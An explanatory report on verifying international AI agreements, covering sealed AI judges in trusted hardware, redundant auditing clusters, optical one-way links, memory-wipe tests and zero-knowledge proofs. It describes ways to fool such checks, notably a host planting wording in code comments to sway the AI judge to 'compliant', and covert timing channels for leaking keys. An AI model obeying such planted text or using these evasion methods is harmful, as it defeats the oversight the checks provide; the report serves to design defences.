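Here qᵢ is the judge's i-th request and aᵢ is the host's reply. Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so if the host later altered its third reply, the third fingerprint and all later ones would no longer match. The host signs the latest fingerprint after each verdict, so it can't later claim that it showed the judge different files.

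The inspecting party, B, receives a signed certificate for each answer but no explanation. The judge writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the host, A, can read it. This partly solves the problem of sealed verdicts that come without reasons. If the judge returned "not compliant", A could read the reasons and publish whichever part helped its defence, but B could not show them to its allies unless A released them.

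A dishonest inspecting party could use its questions to steal a secret, for example by asking about an encryption key one digit at a time. The limit on questions is meant to prevent this. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 40 answers release at most 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key or a model's weights.

Rowstron tested the protocol on 21 computer science papers with public code, which he treated as if it were secret. He ran each audit once with the right paper and once with a wrong paper chosen at random from the other 20. Two of his five main questions concerned the match between paper and code:

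| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from the code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |

Rowstron looked into the five unexpected answers in the middle column, and they seemed correct to him. In one case, a second AI tool found that the published source files were empty shells.

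It is fairly easy to tell that a random paper does not belong to a piece of code, but a state that wanted to cheat would prepare records that closely resembled a compliant project. Rowstron's audit of his own system came closer to that situation. A draft of his paper described limits on the number of questions, but he had not yet programmed them. The audit reported that the code only partly implemented the paper and listed the limits among the missing features. A treaty inspector would hope to find that kind of gap, though this is a single case and nobody was trying to hide the gap.

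The other three questions were whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. These were about the code alone, so the choice of paper should have made no difference to the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed between the two runs. For five of the projects, the verdict on the cryptography switched between yes and no. Rowstron considers the changed answers borderline and suggests reporting probabilities. Changed answers would be a bigger problem for a treaty, because a state judged "not compliant" could ask for a second run and might well be cleared.

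Rowstron also compared the results with those of Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool that had full access to the code. Gemini CLI agreed with every answer about whether the paper matched the code and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. For one project, the judge had reported insecure home-made cryptography, but the coding tool found only a standard library, used correctly. The comparison could easily have missed errors, since both systems used the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

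Each audit with the right paper took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 questions. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions, so the example limit would have ended them early unless the host treated each main question as a separate session.

Rowstron's experiment tested the judge's judgment but not its secrecy. His computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he simulated the trusted execution environment. The judge also sent what it read over the internet to Google's model, because the smaller models that could have run inside such an environment were less capable. He expects secure hardware for the largest models to make this compromise unnecessary.

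### A prototype on secure hardware

Duddu and He ran their models inside secure hardware, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. They describe their Trusted Model Environment (September 2026) as the first design and implementation of a general tool for private computation that depends on meaning.

They tried it on three tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about a private document. In the second, it found the categories that several private lists had in common. For instance, three clinics could each submit a list of drugs and learn only which types they all prescribe. In the third, the model used a private database to answer questions.

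Their model replies in free text, which can reveal a secret in many more ways than a one-word verdict can. They therefore train it to withhold sensitive details even when they alter its internal calculations to push it towards a leak. A second model then checks each answer and rewrites it if it gives anything away. The system also pads every answer to a fixed length, so that nobody can learn anything from how long the model takes. The hardware signs a statement linking the model, the input and the answer.

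The table below gives the range across the three models tested. The leak figures are the share of answers to an attacker that revealed a sensitive detail, directly or indirectly.

| Task | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected | Leaks, unprotected | Leaks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Categories in common | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
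| Questions from a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

For the two question-answering tasks, the accuracy score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's. If the reference is "ninth century", the correct answer "in the ninth century" scores 0.8 because it adds "in" (the score ignores "the"). The figures therefore understate how often the answers were correct. They are mainly useful for showing that the protections reduced accuracy only slightly, except for one model whose score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on the second task.

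The unprotected figures show that secure hardware alone does not protect secrets if the model's output is unrestricted. A sealed judge would avoid most of this problem because its filter blocks everything except the agreed answers. The protected leak figures are probably too low, since Duddu and He counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, such as names, places and dates. That tool would not mark an unusual training method as sensitive.

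Running times were modest. Answering a question about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, the leak check added about 9 seconds, and a rewrite, if needed, took another 29. The signed statements added less than 0.2% to the running time. By comparison, one earlier system that ran a model of similar size entirely under cryptography took about five minutes to produce a single token (a word or part of one).

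The database task was harder to scale. An observer who can see which records the model opens may be able to guess what the question was about, so the system reads every record for every question. This cut the observer's success rate from 63% to 5%, but Duddu and He say it becomes impractical above about 100,000 records. The logs of a large training run could easily exceed that. A judge in a guarded building might not need this protection if nobody outside could watch its memory.

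Duddu and He used small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, so that everything would fit on one chip. They expect larger models to work the same way. They also assume that everyone trusts Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, and they leave out side channels, which leak information through physical signs such as power use.

### Appeals and limits on the questions

A sealed judge will sometimes be wrong, so an innocent host needs a way to challenge it. *Auditor in a box* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that comes with working software, proposes an appeal inside the enclosure. Its system also runs in a real trusted execution environment. The two parties sign a plan that specifies the inputs, prompts, steps and outputs, and an open model carries out the plan.

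Suppose the judge flags A because of the virology papers. A has a fixed time to submit more evidence, such as an earlier plan for a general science library, or to propose a follow-up question that would clear it. The judge considers the appeal under prompts that both sides have signed, so B never sees the evidence. The reasoning is that some fact would correct any mistaken flag, and that an honest host can supply it but a guilty one cannot. If appeals work, the parties can set the judge to flag more readily, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed violations.

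The argument is weaker for old records. A might be innocent but unable to prove it if the engineer who chose the papers has left and nobody wrote down the reason. A guilty host could also keep appealing until one appeal happened to work. The post suggests a public log of rejected appeals, so that B could at least see that A had tried many times.

A signed plan also protects the host from questions added later. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) applies this idea to AI companies that monitor their customers' chats. Such a company could quietly turn a system that looks for dangerous requests into a tool for general surveillance. Under the proposed protocol, both parties must sign again before the scope can change. In a treaty, this would stop B from using an inspection about biological weapons to ask about A's military software.

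The same feature prevents the judge from following up on something important that nobody thought to ask about. *Auditor in a box* proposes combining the judge with human visits. An outside evaluator would spend time inside an AI company, work out which questions matter, and set up a sealed judge to answer one of them regularly, perhaps with one bit a week. The evaluator would return occasionally to look for new questions and check that the judge was still connected to the company's real systems.

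### What the supporters concede

Shumailov and colleagues call their scheme's guarantees heuristic, whereas cryptography offers proofs. They think further research could strengthen these guarantees but never turn them into a full proof. A proof of correctness would have to show that the judge's answer equals F, and a question in ordinary language has no exact F to compare it with. Cryptography cannot handle such questions for the same reason, whereas the scheme can answer them without a proof.

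Privacy is easier to protect than correctness. An output filter can be a few lines of ordinary code that both sides understand, and it limits what leaves through the official channel whatever the model does. The remaining risk to A's secrets comes from the hardware and side channels. But no comparable filter can stop the judge from giving the wrong one of its two permitted answers.

Shumailov and colleagues also found that an older Gemini model did badly on a puzzle with exact rules. They suggest the AI model should handle questions about meaning and leave exact calculations to conventional programs or cryptography. Even a much better model might lack the background to understand a host's records. For example, according to *Auditor in a box*, it could be impossible to tell from the files alone how a company's computing cluster divides up its work.

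Both sides will want to examine the model before they accept it, but this also lets A run its own copy and search for wording that produces a "compliant" verdict. A could then hide that wording in a code comment among thousands of files. Rowstron sees no way to keep such instructions out, because the judge has to read the files to assess them. His protocol instead preserves a signed record of everything the judge read, so cheating leaves evidence. That may deter a company that could end up in court. In a dispute between states, however, B's copy of the full record would stay encrypted unless A released the key, so B would need A's help to prove that A had cheated.

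## The case for a sealed room with no shared trusted device

The prototypes in the last section were designed to run the judge on one machine that both sides trust. If rival states can't agree on such a machine, they could put several in the sealed room, each from a different supplier, and release an answer only when all the machines produce the same one. Each state would need to trust only its own machine. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) sets out a plan for a room like this. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and published the plan as a working draft so experts could point out mistakes.

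### Why a shared chip is hard to trust

A state that relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) also relies on the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and everyone who handled it afterwards. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial supplier to resist a foreign government, let alone its own. Beijing might suspect that American intelligence had asked Nvidia for a hidden way into its chips, and Washington would have the same worry about Huawei.

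Inspecting a chip would not prove that nobody had altered it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford group's report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Engineers could photograph each layer and then strip it off to reach the next, but the chip would no longer be usable. They also can't prove that two chips are identical, so inspecting a sample would not show that the remaining chips were unaltered. Sampling might catch a state that had altered thousands of chips, but one altered chip could be enough to expose the records in a sealed room.

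The two sides could instead watch the chip being designed and made. But companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC guard those processes closely, and their governments would probably resist. Engineers can check an old-fashioned chip with a single layer of large components, but such a chip would be far too slow to run a large AI model.

The host also has the machine in its building. Remote attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a host that extracted this key could sign a false statement that the agreed judge was running. Harack and colleagues note that the security of such keys is still in doubt, and that Nvidia did not design the H100 generation's protected mode to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

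Side channels threaten A's secrets even if the chip is genuine. A processor's power use varies with the work it is doing. According to research that Harack and colleagues cite, an attacker who samples a graphics chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data even when the protected mode is on.

### What the defenders of TEEs reply

The best argument for TEEs is that they already exist. Nvidia's recent AI chips have the necessary features, whereas a new security feature would take years to design, manufacture and install in enough machines to matter. Harack and colleagues therefore consider existing TEEs extremely useful for verification, and think they could quickly cover an important share of the world's AI computing.

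They also propose guarding against physical attacks by having both sides inspect the machines at the start and then watch them continuously with cameras and other sensors. A would then have no opportunity to open a chip and look for its key. Separate devices, each with its own key, could record network traffic and power use. To hide a forbidden training run, A would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

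Guards and cameras can stop A from tampering with a chip after installation, but they can't reveal a flaw added at the factory. Cankaya also relies on guards and cameras, so the main disagreement is over the chip's maker. Harack and colleagues concede that a capable state could find flaws in today's TEEs, and they call for more research on how well TEEs would resist extremely sophisticated attacks.

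### Three machines that check one another

Cankaya's auditing environment contains at least three small clusters of computers. The host, the inspecting party and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters come from separate supply chains and use different hardware and software, so an attack that works on one should fail on the others. They sit inside the host's data centre and connect to outside networks only through a few controlled links. They might fill only three server racks, which would make the room much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

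Suppose B wants to check some of the answers that A's AI models produced last Tuesday. B already holds hashes of A's network traffic from that day. The inspection would go like this:

1. B sends the room the hashes of the records it has chosen.
2. A supplies the records in readable form, and a splitter passes an identical copy to each cluster.
3. Each cluster hashes its copy and confirms that the result matches B's list.
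4. Each cluster repeats the computation described in the records, to confirm that A's model really produced those answers.
5. Each cluster runs the agreed compliance checks, which could include an AI judge.
6. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room and both governments receive it.

If everything is in order, the message might list the hashes that B asked about. If the checks find a violation, it could give the hash of the suspicious record. A fails the inspection outright if a record is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different result, A may have lied about what it ran, or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two governments investigate. A machine could also disagree on purpose to leak a little information.

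B's cluster can read A's secrets, but it can't send out anything that A's cluster hasn't also produced. A's cluster could falsely report "compliant", but B's cluster would report a different result, and the mismatch would start an investigation. So each side needs to trust only its own cluster, provided that the links between the clusters work as intended. If the two results differ, the third cluster can help by showing which one is the outlier.

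Engineers already use redundant computers in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, and let the system act only if the computers' results match. Those systems usually guard against accidental faults, but treaty inspectors would face saboteurs who had studied the design and could practise on a replica.

Cankaya argues that the defence can still succeed because a government that cheats on a treaty usually wants to keep it secret. Such a government will hold back if

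probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If A would gain 10 from cheating and lose 100 from exposure (the numbers are invented), any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. An attacker would also have to defeat every layer of the system at once, every time. The reasoning is weaker for a government about to leave the treaty anyway, since it would lose little from exposure. A can also take less comfort from it about theft, because A can't recover a secret that B has already stolen.

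### Links that carry only the answer

The clusters have to receive records and send out verdicts, so every cable could leak information. Cankaya would control these cables with optical parts that contain no electronics and are simple enough for both sides to inspect.

A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can check the joint under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the inspector can choose a splitter without warning and take it to a laboratory while staff install a spare.

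B's requests enter through a one-way link. B's sending device has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving device has a detector but no laser. An isolator between them lets light through in one direction only. A also watches the line through splitters on both sides of the isolator, so A will see any light that travels the wrong way.

Outgoing verdicts need a different protection, because B's cluster could send the right word and still hide a message in the way it sends that word. For example, it might wait 3 milliseconds before a verdict to signal a 0 and 7 milliseconds to signal a 1. After 256 verdicts, B could have an encryption key. The cluster could also hide information in slight changes to the light's colour or brightness.

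To prevent this, A places its own converter on the line. The converter turns the incoming light into electrical bits and resends them with a new laser, so variations in the original light don't carry over. It can also hold verdicts and release them in batches or at random times, which removes the timing signal.

Now B has to worry that A's converter might change "not compliant" to "compliant". Another splitter therefore sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to B's cluster, which compares it with the verdict it sent. If they differ, B's cluster has detected the fraud, but it still needs a way to get a warning out of a locked room in A's data centre. Cankaya acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out a secure alarm for the network recorders, which use the same kind of cross-check.

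Information can also escape through radio waves, sound and power cables. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to reduce these leaks to below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. That might be good enough for A's main servers, because smuggling out a terabyte of model weights at 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak from the auditing room at that rate in under a second, so the room needs much stronger shielding than the rest of the data centre. Cankaya has not yet settled how to supply the room with power securely.

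### A small device that checks a fast one

Cankaya says a state should treat any foreign-made chip as untrusted, even after an inspection. Few states could follow that rule for fast AI chips, because only a handful of companies can design or make them. Cankaya therefore proposes giving each cluster a small trusted device, the instructor, and a fast untrusted machine, the executor.

The instructor holds A's claim about what a computation produced. It sends the executor only the inputs and compares the result with the claim. For example, if A claims that 37 × 43 = 1,591, the instructor sends only "37 × 43". A sabotaged executor could repeat the claimed answer if it received it, so withholding the answer means the executor has to do the multiplication or risk a mismatch.

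In a real inspection, the inputs would be an AI model and a prompt, and the claim would include a long list of numbers the model calculates on the way to its answer. The executor could be an ordinary commercial AI chip. The instructor only has to store, send and compare data, so a state might build it from simple programmable circuits and prove mathematically that they work correctly. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, an earlier research prototype that put a small device between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The device took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

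Hiding the expected answer protects an AI judge's verdict much less than it protects a list of intermediate numbers. Nobody could guess thousands of numbers, but a sabotaged executor could print "compliant" every time and often be right. The clusters could make this harder by comparing the judge's full working notes inside the room as well as the verdict, because a sabotaged executor would then have to reproduce everything the judge had written on the other clusters.

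Even this would fail if all three executors used the same commercial chip and somebody had sabotaged the whole product line. The three sets of notes would match because they would all be wrong in the same way. So at least one cluster that each side trusts would need a fast chip from a different source, which brings back part of the supply problem the instructor was supposed to solve.

### How the Oxford group's designs differ

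Harack and colleagues describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which a host can prove exactly what its computers did without revealing anything else. They propose two ways to come close to it. One uses the TEE features of the host's own AI chips to produce commitments to its code and data, and the other uses recording devices on the host's network to produce them. In both cases, the host later sends the actual records to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, and software there tests them against the treaty's rules.

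The neutral data centre would itself use TEEs, so although the network recorders can remove the need for TEEs in A's own servers, A's readable records still end up on a chip that both sides must trust. Harack and colleagues suggest using two or three independently built recorders if the parties can't agree on one. Cankaya applies the same principle to the room where the judge works.

The designs also differ on where to put that room. Cankaya prefers A's own data centre, so that no secret leaves the building even in encrypted form. But A may have many data centres, and each extra room gives B another chance to steal something. A neutral site would concentrate the security work in one place, though its host country could seize the equipment in a crisis. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral sites in different countries for the most important checks.

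A treaty could also draw the security boundary around different amounts of hardware. Harack and colleagues consider four main sizes:

| Enclosure | Contents | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | One AI chip | Works close to the computation itself | Most important models need more than one chip |
| Pod | Dozens to hundreds of AI chips | Matches the size of real AI jobs | Inspectors may have to watch every repair |
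| Shipping container | One or more pods | A military can hide its location after inspection | Repairs may mean bringing it back |
| Data centre | All the machines on a site | Gives inspectors one perimeter to guard | They must rule out every hidden transmitter |

The container is the most speculative of these. Both sides would inspect the computers, seal the container and fit it with tamper sensors. A would then move it to a secret location. Harack and colleagues warn that B might find it by setting off a small earthquake and noting exactly when the sensors shook. A could reduce this risk by using less precise sensors.

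They also propose a shared workshop where engineers from both sides examine new equipment together. Neither side would have to hand over equipment for the other to examine in private, which would help with the nuclear laboratories' old problem of who holds the device last. Cankaya's plan leaves open how to install the three clusters securely, so it could use such a workshop too.

### Proving that the room has forgotten

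After an inspection, the memory of B's cluster contains A's secrets. Cutting the power clears ordinary working memory but leaves disks untouched, and A can't take B's word that a disk is empty. Cankaya describes a way to test this, mainly as a check for hidden data on the host's own servers. In the auditing room the roles would be reversed, with A testing B's machine:

1. A establishes how much memory and disk space the machine has.
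2. A fills all of it with random data. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine has no room to keep anything else.
3. A picks positions at random and asks the machine what is stored there.
4. A times each reply.

The timing matters because B's machine might keep A's secrets and store the random data somewhere else. Local working memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds. Fetching data from a neighbouring server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds, and even a very fast disk takes about 3. A late reply therefore suggests that the data was not in local working memory. The deadline must also be too short for the machine to recalculate the data, which it could do if it had generated the data itself from a formula.

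If the machine has kept a fraction f of its memory for something else, the chance that n random questions will expose it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the machine has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and has secretly kept 10 gigabytes of A's records. Then f is 1%, and 300 questions have about a 95% chance of finding a gap. If it has kept only one megabyte, A needs about three million questions for the same chance. To find a single 32-byte encryption key, A would have to check nearly every position, so the method is much better at detecting large thefts, such as a model, than small ones, such as a password.

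Cankaya estimates that wiping all the working memory in a pod would take tens of minutes. Wiping solid-state disks would take hours because they write data more slowly. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments on memory wiping for AI verification, which Cankaya describes as early work in progress.

Researchers have tested similar methods on much simpler hardware. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first measurements of methods that make a cheap internet-connected device erase its memory and send back proof. The methods were practical, although slow devices could take several seconds. The best method depended on the device's speed and memory, the network and the level of security required. These results are encouraging, but an AI cluster has vastly more memory, and its many fast connections could let one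 machine use another's memory.

Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one AI server's memory from that of a nearby server. In a small sealed room, staff could avoid this problem by unplugging the cables between machines. Hidden storage is harder to deal with. Solid-state drives contain spare capacity that the user can't normally reach, and B could have added an undeclared memory chip. A would fill all the declared space and never test the hidden storage. It might be safest to keep B's cluster in the room permanently and destroy it at the end of its life.

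### Getting the same answer from every machine

An AI judge in this room must give identical output on different hardware, because any difference blocks the verdict. This is usually easy to achieve with ordinary programs, but language models often fail to do it.

The trouble comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds back to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up a huge number of values and may do so in different orders. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ too.

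If the judge examined 1,000 records a day and rounding changed 1% of the verdicts, the two governments would have about ten unexplained disagreements to investigate each day. Cheating could go unnoticed among them, and a nervous government might mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Cankaya warns that too many false alarms could cause an agreement to collapse, and recommends testing thoroughly beforehand to learn which faults are normal.

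One solution is to make every machine add in the same order. Cankaya cites Verde, a research system that got bit-for-bit identical results from language models on several kinds of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of addition and using more precise numbers. But those chips all came from Nvidia, and the room needs chips from independent suppliers.

To repeat A's original computations, the room also has to do the arithmetic in the same order as A's chips did. Cankaya would have A record the type of chip, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. A different machine could then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using software that was not built for speed. It is still unclear how slow the method would be for a leading model, or how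 much delay would be acceptable under a treaty.

The judge itself should be easier to control, because the two sides choose its software and can fix the order of operations in advance. They would also have to give each copy the same files in the same order, and the same random numbers if it uses any. Otherwise the copies could give different answers to borderline questions, as Rowstron's judge did when it audited the same code repeatedly.

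The judge must also fit on the clusters, work without the internet and give answers too short to hide a message in. Both sides could later approve an improved judge, and the small trusted devices would check both sides' signatures before loading it. B could then use the new judge on old records, so a cheating host would have to hide its violations from future judges as well as the current one.

The three clusters could agree on a wrong verdict. Cross-checking can catch a sabotaged machine because their hardware and software differ, but all three must run the same AI model to produce identical output. A misleading comment that A planted in its files would probably fool all three copies in the same way.

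## The case for mathematical proof instead of AI judgment

With a mathematical proof, nobody has to judge what the files mean, so a planted comment can't sway the result. The host runs an agreed calculation on its own computers and sends the inspecting party a proof that the result is correct. The inspecting party's machines never read the secret files, so the two sides don't need a sealed room or a chip they both trust. The inspecting party could also show the proof to its allies, who could check it themselves. Cankaya would replace the auditing room with such proofs if they become practical.

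### What a proof guarantees

A classic puzzle shows how a zero-knowledge proof can work. Suppose A has a diagram of dots with 20 lines between them. A claims to know how to colour the dots red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, and wants to convince B without revealing the colouring.

1. A swaps the three colours at random, for instance by making every red dot blue, every blue dot green and every green dot red.
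2. A sends B a separate commitment to each dot's colour. Each one also includes a random number, so B can't find the colour by hashing all three possibilities.
3. B picks a line.
4. A reveals the colours at its two ends. B checks that they differ and match the commitments.
5. They repeat the process with a new random swap.

Completeness means that an honest host can convince the inspecting party. If A's colouring is correct, every line B picks will pass.

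Soundness means that a host with a false claim will almost certainly fail. If A's colouring breaks the rule on even one line, B has at least a 5% chance of picking such a line in each round. A's chance of surviving 200 rounds is at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing except that the claim is true. In each round, B sees two different colours in a random order. B could have made up such pairs without A's help, so they contain no information about the colouring. The formal definition uses the same idea. As Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a program that doesn't know the secret must be able to produce a fake record of the exchange that no feasible computation could distinguish from a real one.

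In most modern systems, A derives the random choices from a hash of its own commitments, so it can send the whole proof in one message. The guarantee then holds only if A cannot break the cryptography with any realistic amount of computing.

### What the circuit contains

For an AI model, the host proves a statement of the form

C(x, w) = y

Here x is the public input, such as a prompt, and y is the model's output. The secret w includes the model's weights and every intermediate value, and C is the agreed computation. The host must also show that the weights in w match a commitment it made earlier. Otherwise it could use a different model for the proof.

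C is a circuit, which here means a very long list of simple equations. Suppose one small part of a model multiplies the inputs 3 and 5 by the secret weights 2 and −1 and adds the results. The circuit would contain three equations: 3 × 2 = 6, 5 × (−1) = −5 and 6 + (−5) = 1. A large model does this billions of times for each token. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how proof systems handle the main parts:

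- **Multiplication:** Most of the work consists of adding up long lists of products. A method called sumcheck lets the inspecting party check a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds.
- **Other functions:** Some steps are awkward to write as multiplication and addition. The designers put every valid pair of input and output in a table, and the host proves that each pair it used is in the table.
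- **Commitments:** The host proves that the weights and intermediate values in these equations are the ones it committed to.

A complete circuit must also cover how the model chooses each token and when it stops. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) includes both, along with any random numbers used in the choice.

These systems use clock arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero after a maximum. If the clock returned to zero at 101, 150 and 49 would count as the same number, and a dishonest host could pass off one as the other. Solberg's clock returns to zero at about 2.1 billion, and the proof includes limits on every quantity so that no sum can go past that point.

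Proofs take a lot of computation mainly because the host must commit to so many intermediate values. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens, a model with 32 billion weights produces about 600 billion of them. AI chips are also built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers.

Most systems therefore prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. But the host would have to use the whole-number version in its daily operations, or the proof would describe a calculation the host never ran. Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside a proof.

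The circuit can also reveal the model's design. Standard systems hide the weights but make the number and size of the layers public, because the equations depend on both. Researchers have found a way to hide the design of image-recognition networks, except for their approximate size.

### What proofs cost now

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. An earlier system had needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million weights. The newest systems are much faster:

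| System | Weights in the model | Proving time per token | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | Slow by current standards |
| Sable | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | Can leak secret data |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds | Figure comes from the company's blog |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds | Checks only one output token by default |

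Sable takes about one-seventeenth as long per token as zkLLM, for a model more than twice as large. Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems use different chips, security levels and input lengths. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, more than 40 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents at public chip rental prices.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the calculation. This is a serious problem for a treaty, since Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs could expose a model's secret weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

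FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. Solberg says it was developed at the same time as Sable and credits it with smaller proofs and a computer-checked security argument. It can use one commitment to the weights for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. It also doesn't check the random choices a model makes when picking words, or whether somebody cut an answer short.

Some published speeds are only projections. *NanoZK* (2026) calculates its times for a graphics chip from tests of much smaller networks on ordinary processors, and labels them as projections. A treaty negotiator would need to ask for measured speeds.

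### How much a random sample can rule out

A can first commit to all its records, and B can then choose some at random for A to prove, so B doesn't need a proof for everything A's computers do.

The calculation works as it did for the random questions that test whether a machine has wiped its memory. If a share p of the records breaks the rule, the chance that n random checks all miss the violations is

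(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a given share with 95% confidence, B needs this chance to be 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 clean checks rule out a violation share above about 0.1%.

Cankaya applies this to a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, one chip can make about 108 proofs a day, so 100 chips can make about 10,800. If every proof succeeds, B can be 95% confident that no more than 3/10,800, or about 0.028%, of the day's requests broke the rule. This takes 0.05% as many chips as the fleet and checks only one request in 1.6 million.

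The percentage depends on the number of checks, not the size of the fleet. But 0.028% of 17 billion requests a day is still about 4.7 million. That might be acceptable for a rule about which models a company may run, but it would be of little use if a single answer about a biological weapon could cause a disaster.

The longer A cheats, the more likely it is to be caught. If A broke the rule in 0.01% of requests, it would have about a 34% chance of escaping detection for one day, but less than a 0.5% chance for five days.

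The calculation also assumes that each check detects any violation present. If checks detected only half of violations, the share B could rule out would double to about 0.056%. A proof can reliably show that a declared model produced an answer, but not, on its own, that the answer was harmless.

Cankaya estimates that a proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation, and so would need 1,000 chips instead of 100. The estimate assumes that the computation keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did for zkLLM, but zkLLM was tested only on models with up to 13 billion weights.

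Newer systems could rule out a smaller share. At Sable's speed, 100 chips could make about 93,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out any share above 0.003%. But in just over five hours, they would also reach the 20,000 proofs that could expose A's weights. A treaty would need a system with both Sable's speed and real zero knowledge.

### Proofs about training

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it can take a hundred thousand steps or more, each adjusting the model's weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves fine-tuning, a limited form of training that changes only a small add-on to a finished model. According to Xia and colleagues, each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Baker and colleagues at RAND estimate that proving a full training run would cost roughly 500,000 times as much as the training.

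Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this cost comes from trying to prove every calculation. Under their design, the host proves only a random sample:

1. Before training, A publishes commitments to its training procedure, its data and the model's starting weights.
2. During training, A's computers commit to selected intermediate values at every step. A device that B has installed on the cables between machines separately hashes the traffic.
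3. Once A can no longer change these commitments, B reveals which steps and values it wants to check. B chose them by a secret random number that it committed to before training.
4. A repeats the relevant calculations and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones.

One matrix multiplication in a large model can produce more than 30 million numbers. If 1% of them are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss every error is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. A can open one number at a time because it uses a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that ties all the numbers to one short commitment.

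The proof would also cover the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding, so A would not have to switch to whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. One step for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, takes about a second to run. Even with sampling, proving it would occupy 1,024 chips for seven hours and cost about $14,000.

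They would prove only ten complete steps in a run of 100,000, along with thousands of smaller pieces. That would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Making the training exactly repeatable would add more overhead. In their tests, it slowed a much smaller model by 1.6% to 8.2%. They estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10% and think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about three years.

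### The assumptions behind the training proposal

The riskiest assumption is that the method will work for backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips normally use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to start with a model of one million weights, and they acknowledge that they would have to redesign the protocol if this failed. Their figures for proving speed and the number of equations are also estimates.

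The design covers only the first main stage of training, in a single data centre, for a model that uses all its weights on every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It also needs further work to cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many leading models do.

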